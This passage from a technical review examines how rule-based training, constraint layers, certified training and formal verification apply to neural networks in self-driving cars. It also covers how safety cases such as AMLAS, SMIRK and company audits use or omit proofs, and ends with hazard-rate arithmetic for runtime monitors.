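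Cordeiro and colleagues describe differentiable logic as the weakest form of training for a property. A low penalty shows only that the network nearly satisfies the property on its training inputs, and does not prove that it does so on the inputs between them.

### Logical rules for road videos

The best-known driving experiment with such rules uses 22 videos of about eight minutes each, in which people drew boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box has one or more of 41 labels, such as "cyclist", "turn left" or "incoming lane". In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) added 243 rules, 214 of which forbid two labels from applying to the same box. The rules reduce the number of possible label combinations from about 2.2 trillion to 5 million.

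Six existing detectors broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Most of these violations are probably missing labels rather than contradictions. When the researchers accepted only labels with a score above 0.9, which should make contradictions rarer, the share of predictions that broke a rule rose to 99%. Most predictions also broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two, the one that requires a road user or traffic light and the one that requires a location. If some of the unlabelled boxes contained only background, leaving them blank was correct. All six detectors also produced some real contradictions, such as reporting a light as both red and green.

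The next experiments tested penalties, corrections to the finished output, and both together. A correction switches labels on or off until every rule holds. The table gives the average score of the six detectors, out of 100, on a standard measure that rewards finding labelled objects without false alarms.

| Use of the rules | Average score | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | More than 90% |
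| Łukasiewicz penalty in training | 30.3 | No significant reduction |
| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 29.3 | None |
| Correction that prefers to change unreliable labels | 29.6 | None |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and the second correction | 30.4 | None |

The penalty therefore made the detectors slightly more accurate but did not make them obey the rules, which would matter more to a safety engineer. Even the gain is uncertain, because it is less than one point and the researchers reported results from the best settings for each detector. The corrections, by contrast, removed every violation. Finding the smallest correction is NP-complete in general, but with these rules a solver needed only about a millisecond per prediction. Correcting a hundred boxes in one frame would take about a tenth of a second if they were handled one after another.

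Rules seem most useful when labelled data is scarce. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) trained one of the detectors on different shares of the same videos. The Łukasiewicz penalty raised the score from 26.8 to 29.1 with 20% of the labels, and from 33.4 to 34.4 with all of them. The Gödel penalty raised it by almost four points with 20% of the labels but lowered it by more than one with all of them. Because a penalty can be computed without labels, the researchers could also apply it to unlabelled video, which improved the detector further.

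Computing the penalties takes a lot of memory because the usual method checks every rule against every label for each of the tens of thousands of boxes a detector considers per frame. On a graphics card with 24 GiB of memory, this method could handle at most 40 of the 243 rules. Most rules involve only two labels, so Stoian and colleagues made all 243 fit by skipping the labels that a rule does not mention. On the larger *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) dataset, training with rules still took about 2.75 times as long as training without them.

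### Layers that cannot break the rule

A correction can also be part of the network. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use a final layer that sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For the traffic light with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, treated as independent probabilities, the layer works like this:

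| Combination | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.42 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Green only | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The network now reports a red light, and it cannot report both colours for any image. This holds however large the network is and however badly it was trained. For a rule that concerns only the outputs, such a layer gives a stronger guarantee than any neural network verifier can currently provide for a large detector, and it does so without a verifier having to be run. The safety case would still need evidence that the layer's code is correct.

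The guarantee covers only the consistency of the outputs, not their correctness, so a detector that classifies every red light as green still satisfies the rule. A layer also cannot enforce "report every pedestrian", because its only information about where pedestrians are comes from the scores.

A layer can enforce the stopping-distance rule by limiting y to 0.5 whenever the measured gap is too short. Such a layer is a guard built into the network and, like any other guard, depends on correct measurements. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) offers layers for logical rules and for linear inequalities. A developer can attach them to a finished network or include them in training, so that the network learns with the rule in force. On the road videos, including the layer in training raised the detection score from 28.8 to 30.3.

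### A network for a LEGO road

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried training a network with a rule and then verifying it. They built a track from LEGO road plates and placed a small robot car at various points on it. The car's camera took 385 pictures, and the team marked the centre of the path in each.

To make verification feasible, they reduced the pictures to 112 by 112 grey pixels and designed a small network with 234,136 weights. It has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. After each convolutional layer, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block of four. The output passes through a smooth function called tanh and gives the horizontal and vertical position of the path's centre.

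The rule was local robustness, here a limit on how far a small pixel change may move the predicted centre. The team trained one network on the images alone and another on the images with an added Gödel-logic penalty. During training, a search looked for the small pixel change that most violated the rule, and the penalty was calculated from the network's output for the changed image. Another procedure automatically adjusted the weight λ so that neither part of the loss dominated.

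In tests, the second network satisfied the rule far more often and was more accurate on pictures altered to cause errors. This supports the first claim, that training with a rule can reduce violations.

The proofs did not follow. α,β-CROWN was not suitable without modification, because the team found that it was designed for classification and their network predicts a position. They turned to DNNV, a common interface for older verifiers, and managed to install four of them. Two rejected the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and the fourth, ERAN, answered "unknown" after five seconds. The team then used NNV to calculate bounds on the output for one picture, with each position given in pixels:

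| Largest pixel change | Trained on pictures alone | Trained with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Horizontal 9 to 107, vertical 19 to 97 | Horizontal 8 to 107, vertical 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 112 for both | 1 to 112 for both |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Even for a change this small, the bounds allow the path's centre to be almost anywhere in the picture, and training with the rule made them slightly wider. Bukhari and colleagues see this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds alone do not show that because they may be loose. Comparing them with the largest shift a search could find would have separated the two explanations.

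Some of the obstacles were temporary. Max-pooling and tanh caused much of the trouble with the older tools, but α,β-CROWN supports both in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. A team starting today could also design its network without them. But better software support would not necessarily have tightened the bounds, because tight bounds were not a goal of the training.

### Training for the proof itself

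The small network from the section on verification methods shows why a penalty may not help a verifier. It computed y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and for x between −1 and 1 intervals gave an upper bound of 1.5, although y never exceeds 1. The same function can be written differently:

y = ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − x))

Here 0.5 − x lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the inner ReLU outputs between 0 and 1.5. Subtracting that from 1 gives a value between −0.5 and 1, which the outer ReLU restricts to between 0 and 1. Intervals now give the exact maximum, so they prove y ≤ 1.05 at once. Both versions give the same output for every x, so any penalty based on outputs is the same for both and does not steer training towards the version that is easier to verify.

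Certified training calculates bounds during training and penalises the worst output they allow. For the property y ≤ 1.05, the first version would be penalised for its bound of 1.5, and the second would not. Certified training therefore addresses the second claim, that training can make proofs easier, much more directly than differentiable logic does.

Kaulen's six image classifiers for the 2026 competition show how much this can reduce accuracy. He trained them with a method that mixes two estimates of the worst case. One comes from a search, which usually underestimates it, and the other is an interval bound, which overestimates it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves local robustness. Four of the networks classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues report the following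 accuracies and undecided shares for them. The remaining correctly classified images are those with a counterexample.

| Permitted pixel change and network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Correct, counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| 2/255, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| 8/255, standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
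| 8/255, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.8% | 1.3% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95% of such photographs correctly. A network trained for robustness to changes of 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range, misclassifies one image in six. At 8/255, the error rate is more than two in five. Few carmakers would accept these error rates in a sign recogniser, even with proofs of its robustness.

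The wider network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one because the tool left more of its images undecided. The tool found counterexamples for almost the same share of images in both networks, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the wider network is less robust. The wider network accounts for 1,433 of the 2,994 timeouts across all six networks. An assessor who compares networks by certified accuracy alone may therefore reject the better one because the verifier was too slow.

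These results show how many proofs are possible after certified training, but without an ordinary network for comparison, they do not measure how much easier the training made the proofs. A comparison would require training the same architecture both ways and verifying the same properties under the same time limits.

Certified training also handles only some rules. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the stronger methods usually support few kinds of property, whereas differentiable logic can express many kinds of rule. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) combines logical rules with a search for the worst input and demonstrates this on a drone controller. Its input sets can have a different width for each quantity, which suits a controller that takes inputs in both metres and metres per second. The search examines individual inputs, so it gives no guarantee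 by itself.

### The right decision for the wrong reason

Some driving networks first identify concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and then use rules to choose an action. If the training examples show only the correct action, the network can learn the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "pedestrian" in both cases satisfies this rule and always stops when it should. A verifier could prove that it stops whenever it outputs "pedestrian", even though that output is wrong for red lights.

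The mistake becomes dangerous when the two concepts require different actions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes artificial scenes for a self-driving ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would keep driving towards pedestrians if its network had learned to label them as red lights.

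Labelling the concepts as well as the actions can prevent some of these errors. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) tested this on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with labels for safe actions and for 21 concepts. With concept labels, the network recognised the concepts much better but predicted actions slightly less accurately. The network trained without them relied on poor concepts to predict actions, but an engineer who compared only action accuracy would have chosen it. For a safety case, the small loss of accuracy may be worthwhile, because any proof that mentions a pedestrian relies on the network recognising pedestrians correctly.

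### Screening the training data

Experts can also apply their rules to the data before training. If a label breaks a rule, either the label or the rule is wrong, and a person can find out which. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for every labelled box. They considered a rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, but some boxes carried both labels by mistake. They dropped the rule and left the labels unchanged to stay compatible with the existing dataset. That is reasonable for a research benchmark, but a carmaker should correct the labels, since otherwise the network learns the contradiction without a rule that could be used to detect it.

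Screening the training data removes bad examples but does not control how the network behaves on inputs that fall between the good ones, as Cheng and colleagues found with their motorway predictors. Experts may also need to add what is missing, as Prebet and colleagues did for emergency braking, although their new network still failed verification.

Of these experiments, the 1,000 simulated runs in which that network never crashed come closest to supporting the third claim, that expert knowledge in training makes the car safer. But the researchers changed both the network's size and the traffic, so the improvement may not come from the traffic alone. Giunchiglia and colleagues measured how well detectors label recorded videos, and Bukhari and colleagues measured prediction errors and output bounds. Neither counted collisions. To test the claim properly, a team would have to train the same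 network on the same data with and without the rule, then let both versions drive.

### A wrong rule in both places

The example rules in *PiShield* require a traffic light to show exactly one of red, yellow and green. In Britain and Germany, however, lights show red and yellow together just before they turn green. If a team trains a network on ordinary examples from those countries and then tries to prove that it obeys the rule, the verifier will probably find a counterexample near a picture of such a light. An engineer who looks at the counterexample will see that the rule is wrong.

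If the team also uses the rule in training, this warning may disappear. The network learns from the penalty to suppress one of the two lamps, or a layer forces it to, and the proof then succeeds. The network misreads a normal signal even though the training and the proof both worked as intended.

Bortolotti and colleagues explain that an overly strict rule does more harm in a layer than in a penalty. A layer makes the excluded answers impossible, while a penalty only discourages them, so enough correct examples can outweigh the penalty. A rule that is too weak allows some invalid answers in either case.

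In their experiments, language models translated written descriptions into formal rules for 18 tasks. On one visual logic task, a small model produced a rule that allowed only 2% of the valid answers, and the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.70. On the road videos, the largest model's rules allowed 3% more label combinations than the human-written ones, and the score fell from 0.31 to 0.22. But scores fell by almost as much on two other tasks where the model's rules were logically identical to the human-written ones, so the difference in the rules may not be the cause.

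Vehicle lets users apply the same formula in training and proof. This prevents mismatches between the two, which Cordeiro and colleagues report even for simple robustness properties. However, the proof then no longer provides an independent check on the rule.

A team can recover some of that independence with little extra work. It can test each rule against labelled recordings from every country where the car will drive, which would expose the mistake about red and amber as long as the recordings include that phase. It can also have different engineers derive some of the properties from the hazard analysis and keep those out of training. If the network satisfies them too, proving this gives better evidence of what it has learned than proving that it follows the rules it was trained on.

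## How safety cases, standards and engineers use proofs

Most of the researchers in the previous sections could pick a network and a property that suited their tools, but a carmaker has to start from the function it wants to sell and convince an assessor that the evidence is good enough. Surveys of engineers, published safety arguments and company statements give some idea of how often that evidence includes a proof about a network.

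### What engineers wanted in 2017

For the review cited earlier, Borg and colleagues also held six workshops with Volvo Cars, the truck maker Volvo AB and two Swedish engineering firms, using a camera network that detects animals as a shared example. In the summer of 2017 they sent a questionnaire to people who worked on safety-critical systems. Of the 49 who answered, 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn, so the figures are only a rough guide.

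Workshop participants raised several questions about ISO 26262 that nobody could answer. They asked whether a network is a software unit or a component, and whether a team can treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure and give it a target rate. They also asked what complete test coverage means for a network and which measure of accuracy belongs in the requirements. Borg and colleagues concluded that small amendments would not be enough and that the industry needed new standards.

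Academics and practitioners disagreed about proofs. In the 64 papers that the team reviewed, formal methods were the largest category of proposed solutions, with eight, compared with five for test case design. The 49 practitioners were lukewarm about formal methods and preferred simulated tests, which 18 of them called extremely promising and another 12 moderately promising. The workshop participants also favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that compares each input with the training data and hands over to conventional software when the input looks unfamiliar.

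None of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed the difficulty of specifying requirements. This may explain part of the disagreement, because an engineer who can't write down a property has little use for a tool that proves it.

These answers are now out of date. Reluplex, the leading verifier of 2017, worked on networks with 300 ReLUs, and today's tools prove some properties of VGG-16. ISO has since published the standards that the workshops called for. ISO 21448 largely settles the question about hardware failures, because it covers misread images but not broken parts, which fall under ISO 26262. The question about coverage is still open, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each manufacturer to argue how much testing is enough.

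### A camera mirror that was too big to verify

*Verification of Neural Networks: Challenges and Perspectives in the AIDOaRt Project* (Eramo, Fanni and colleagues, 2022) describes a more concrete attempt. AIDOaRt was a three-year European project that began in April 2021 and involved 32 organisations. One of them, the Italian company Abinsula, wanted to build an electronic rear-view mirror with four cameras, each delivering up to 60 images a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels. A network would detect objects in the images and warn the driver.

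The team chose the YOLO detector for its speed and accuracy, then looked at what the best verifiers could handle. The benchmarks in the 2021 competition had 11 convolutional layers, whereas the latest YOLO version had 109. The team concluded that the tools fell far short of what the mirror needed. Their paper contains no proof but outlines three plans for reaching one: shrinking the network by removing connections or storing its weights with fewer bits, verifying only its most important part, or improving the tools.

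Four years later, α,β-CROWN can prove most instances of the competition's YOLO benchmark, largely because the benchmark follows the first of the three plans and uses a much smaller version of the detector. A frame from one of Abinsula's cameras has 6.2 million colour values, 767 times as many as an image in the benchmark. Shrinking the network is legitimate if the small network is the one that runs in the car and it detects vehicles well enough there. If the car runs the large original instead, an assessor can't use a proof about the small network as evidence about it.

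The second plan has a similar limitation because, as with the concept checks by Mangal and colleagues, a proof about one part of a network may not show which photographs it applies to.

### Where published arguments put a proof

Safety engineers often draw an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which each claim branches into narrower claims until every branch ends in evidence. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) uses such a diagram to organise a set of software tools for checking driving networks. The top claim is that the network functions correctly, assuming the hardware and software have no faults. It branches into four claims, one each for data collection, training, testing and operation.

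For data collection, the evidence is a measure of coverage. If a team describes each road image by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface, with two or three options for each, there are 72 combinations. Six photographs of a motorway near Munich cover six of them. With 40 such categories, no team could collect every combination, so the toolkit counts pairs of conditions, such as "night" with "wet". In the Munich example, the six photographs cover 32 of the 57 pairs, and the tool identifies which image would add the most new pairs if collected next.

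The paper places formal verification under testing, and only where experts can state their knowledge formally. Its example is an adaptive cruise control network that receives the boxes drawn around up to ten detected vehicles and picks the one to follow. If the camera has found only eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the network must never choose either. This property is easy to state because the inputs are boxes rather than pixels. The paper shows how to formulate the verification problem but doesn't report whether the network satisfies the property.

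An ordinary line of code could also enforce this property by rejecting any choice that points to an empty slot. A proof that the network picks the right vehicle would be more useful, but an expert would have to define "right" for every arrangement of boxes.

The toolkit records which neurons are active for each training example and, during operation, raises a warning when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern. The comparison is exact, but a match shows only that the network has been in a similar internal state before, and the network may have been wrong then too. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg report that Audi used a proprietary version of the toolkit on a component for motorway manoeuvres.

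*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, gives the most detailed instructions for using a proof. It divides the work into six stages, from the safety requirements to the installed system. In the fifth stage, the team must verify every safety requirement for the network and justify its choice of testing, formal verification or both, so it may verify a requirement by proof alone.

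A team that uses a proof must defend three further claims: that the formal property captures what the safety requirement means, that the mathematical model behaves like the trained network, and that all the assumptions about the car and its surroundings are valid. Under AMLAS, the team justifies the first claim in writing. AMLAS combines the other two in one branch of the argument, which the team must develop itself. The team must also develop the argument that a test platform resembles the real system. Many of the difficulties described in earlier sections, including rounding, quantisation, image models and simulated fog, belong in the branch that combines the two claims.

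AMLAS also warns against the most common kind of proof. Engineers learn little about how a network behaves in rain from a proof that it tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 around one image. Such a proof becomes useful when they translate it into quantities that matter on the road, such as steering angles. The fog study by Ghalan and colleagues does this for steering, but the traffic-sign benchmark does not.

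The people who verify the network must also work independently of those who develop it, and how independently depends on how critical the network is. In testing, this means that developers don't have access to the verification data. The need for independence is another reason to keep some of the properties to be proved out of training, as suggested earlier.

Perception needs a broader argument, because so little of it can be specified. In *Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks*, Schwalbe and Schels (2019) propose dividing the argument into four parts: whether the test cases are representative, whether the network is robust, whether its internal logic makes sense, and whether the system detects failures. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (2020), by Schwalbe and colleagues, instead derives safety requirements from the known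 weaknesses of such networks, including instability and faulty internal logic. Both are templates, and a team has to supply the evidence. A proof of local robustness would fit under robustness or instability, but it could not show that the test images represent the conditions a car will meet on the road.

A proof can also cover the safety argument itself. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) examines an object detector followed by a post-processor, a small program that adjusts the detector's output, and tries to deduce the safety goal logically from the claims that support it. Suppose the post-processor expands every bounding box by 20 pixels on each side. If the edges of the original box are never off by more than 20 pixels, the expanded box always contains the whole pedestrian. The deduction is certain, but the 20-pixel error limit it relies on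 comes from measurements.

This kind of checking can expose a gap that is not visible in a diagram. When the researchers tried to extend the method to probabilities, the deduction failed. They concluded that a probability calculated by combining pieces of evidence in such a diagram should count only as a claim or an upper bound. An assessor who reads that a safety goal holds with 99.9% confidence should therefore ask how the team combined the numbers.

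### A complete safety case without a proof

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS in full and published the result with its code and data. The work continued the project behind the Swedish workshops. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians on country roads, and it exists only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then compresses and rebuilds the image around the detection. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the monitor treats the object as unfamiliar and rejects the detection, so the car does not brake.

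The safety case contains no proof about the network. AMLAS would have allowed one, but the team chose to rely on tests because testing was much more mature for networks of this type. They ran the finished network on 208,884 images that it had not seen during training:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
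| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row counts images without a pedestrian in the total, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%.

The network alone produces too many false detections. The monitor corrects this but raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. It had added only 20 misses on the earlier test data, so the team would not have seen this effect without a separate set of images.

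Of the 2,762 additional misses caused by the monitor's rejections, 2,546 are images of men. With the monitor, the system misses 3.8% of men, compared with less than 0.1% without it, while the figure for women stays at about 0.1%. The team's log of known errors covers partly hidden people, distant children and the monitor's poor performance at close range, but not this difference between men and women. The system still meets every limit because the limits apply to all pedestrians together.

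The team then tested the whole system in simulated traffic. Varying the pedestrian's appearance, speed, position and direction and the car's speed gave 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 scenarios that include every pair of conditions, much as nn-dependability-kit does for images. The car braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m or 20 m away. The car also never braked for a simple shape in its path, such as a cone or a cube. The tests included no other false targets, so they don't show how the car would respond to deer or advertising posters.

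A proof could not have replaced the figures in the table, because they are rates, and a verifier checks whether a property holds for every input in a set. The requirement allows the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians, so no team would try to prove that it never misses one. A proof could support a narrower claim, for example that the network keeps detecting a given pedestrian as fog thickens. The safety case would then need a new requirement about fog, and the team would still have to test how often the network detects pedestrians.

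Even for this small system, AMLAS called for 34 items, including requirements, data sets, logs and arguments. A proof would be part of the evidence for one of the six stages.

### What self-driving companies name as evidence

Companies with vehicles on public roads publish much less than the SMIRK team. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, describes the structure of its safety case in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). The top claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five principles support this claim, covering driving ability, response to faults, continuous improvement, resilience to threats and the company's own trustworthiness. Aurora keeps a separate case for each use. The case for trucks with a person on board includes claims about training that person, and the driverless case replaces these with other claims.

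Aurora calls its technical approach "Verifiable AI". Engineers write clear traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light, into the planner as "invariants", and the system learns from expert drivers how to act within those rules. Aurora points out that a traffic code doesn't specify how quickly a driver should slow down after another car cuts in. The invariants limit what a learned planner may do, much like the guards described earlier, but the name "Verifiable AI" does not mean that anyone has proved a property of a neural network.

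According to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*, the evidence for Aurora's safety case comes from hazard analysis, safety requirements, road driving and simulations of millions of possible scenarios. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, a trade press article, gives a similar list for safety cases in general and adds engineering analyses and closed-course tests.

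In 2026 Aurora hired the engineering firm Edge Case to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the whole argument and checked a sample of claims it chose itself. It compared the safety case with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance, and found it well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. The connection is still relevant to how much weight the review deserves, especially as both companies benefit from a favourable result.

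The sampling also limits what the audit can show. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims, ten of them poorly supported, and an auditor checks 50 at random. The sample has a 60% chance of including none of the ten. An auditor who knows where to look will do better, but a sample can't establish that every claim has good evidence.

Edge Case's announcement does not mention proofs about neural networks. This is only weak evidence that Aurora has none, because the announcement describes a large safety case in a few paragraphs. "Engineering analyses" could include a proof about a small component, and a company may have commercial reasons not to discuss its methods.

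Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months (Waymo, 2025). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mainly describes simulation and checks made while the car is driving. Waymo trains its main model end to end, but the model also produces a structured description of objects and roads, which other software can use to check the model's decisions. This design would also make formal properties easier to write, although the checks would still depend on the description being correct.

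Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, employs an outside assessor too. It lists test results, verification data, process documents and links between requirements and their implementation. Engineers often use "verification" to mean any check against a requirement, including a test, so an outsider can't tell from such a list whether the company has proved anything.

These companies chose to publish their statements and hire their reviewers. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA encourages developers to publish a voluntary assessment covering 12 safety topics, and Aurora's report is one such assessment. The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 make an outside review of the safety case compulsory. A manufacturer could submit a proof as additional evidence but would still have to carry out the required tests.

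### When a proof's assumptions fail

A safety case that relies on a proof must also cover situations where the proof does not apply. Suppose a carmaker has proved that its steering network stays within the limit for every modelled disturbance, such as fog or low sun up to a certain strength. If a lorry then sprays mud over half the lens, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the camera's images, so the car has a monitor meant to detect such conditions.

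All the rates in this example are invented. The assumption fails once in 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor misses one failure in 100, and one missed failure in ten leads to a hazard. The remaining rate is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour

If the target is 10⁻⁸ hazards per hour, the calculated rate of 10⁻⁶ is 100 times too high. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have one hazard a day instead of one every 100 days. A better proof about fog would not change this rate, because the calculation already treats the network as perfect whenever the assumption holds.

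The team could gain the missing factor of 100 in several ways:

| Change | Assumption fails once in | Monitor misses | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Prove the property for many more disturbances | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Build a much better monitor | 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Improve both tenfold | 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ |

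The second row requires more of the verifier, because its bounds loosen as the input set grows. The third requires a better monitor, and the team would have to show that it is that good. To support a miss rate of at most one in 100 with 95% confidence, the monitor must catch about 300 failures in a row. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours of driving, or about four months for 100 cars driving day and night. A miss rate of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 failures and 30 million hours, or 34 years for the same cars.

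Proving the property for more disturbances does not avoid this. The monitor again has to catch only 300 failures, but they now occur once in 100,000 hours, so collecting them also takes 30 million hours. The fourth row leads to the same figure. The team can shorten the work by causing failures deliberately, for example by spraying mud on the lens at a test track, but it then has to argue that the staged failures resemble the real ones, including those nobody has thought of.

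Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate takes the earlier events into account. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network may fail at the same moment. If one in 20 of the network's failures has a cause that also disables the monitor, the monitor misses at least 5% of failures, and the hazard rate rises to at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. SMIRK's monitor has this weakness because it examines the same camera images as the detector. It also does not check objects closer than 10 m, where it proved unreliable. A monitor that uses radar or a second camera would share fewer causes of failure with the network.

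The calculation also leaves out hazards caused by the car's response to an alarm. Suppose the car stops at the roadside after each alarm, and one stop in 10,000 creates a hazard. Stops for the failures that the monitor catches would then add about 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, ten times the target. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every ten hours, the unnecessary stops would add 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times as much as the missed failures in the original calculation. Making the monitor more sensitive to reduce misses may therefore make the car more dangerous, so a team needs to measure both missed failures and false alarms before it chooses a threshold.
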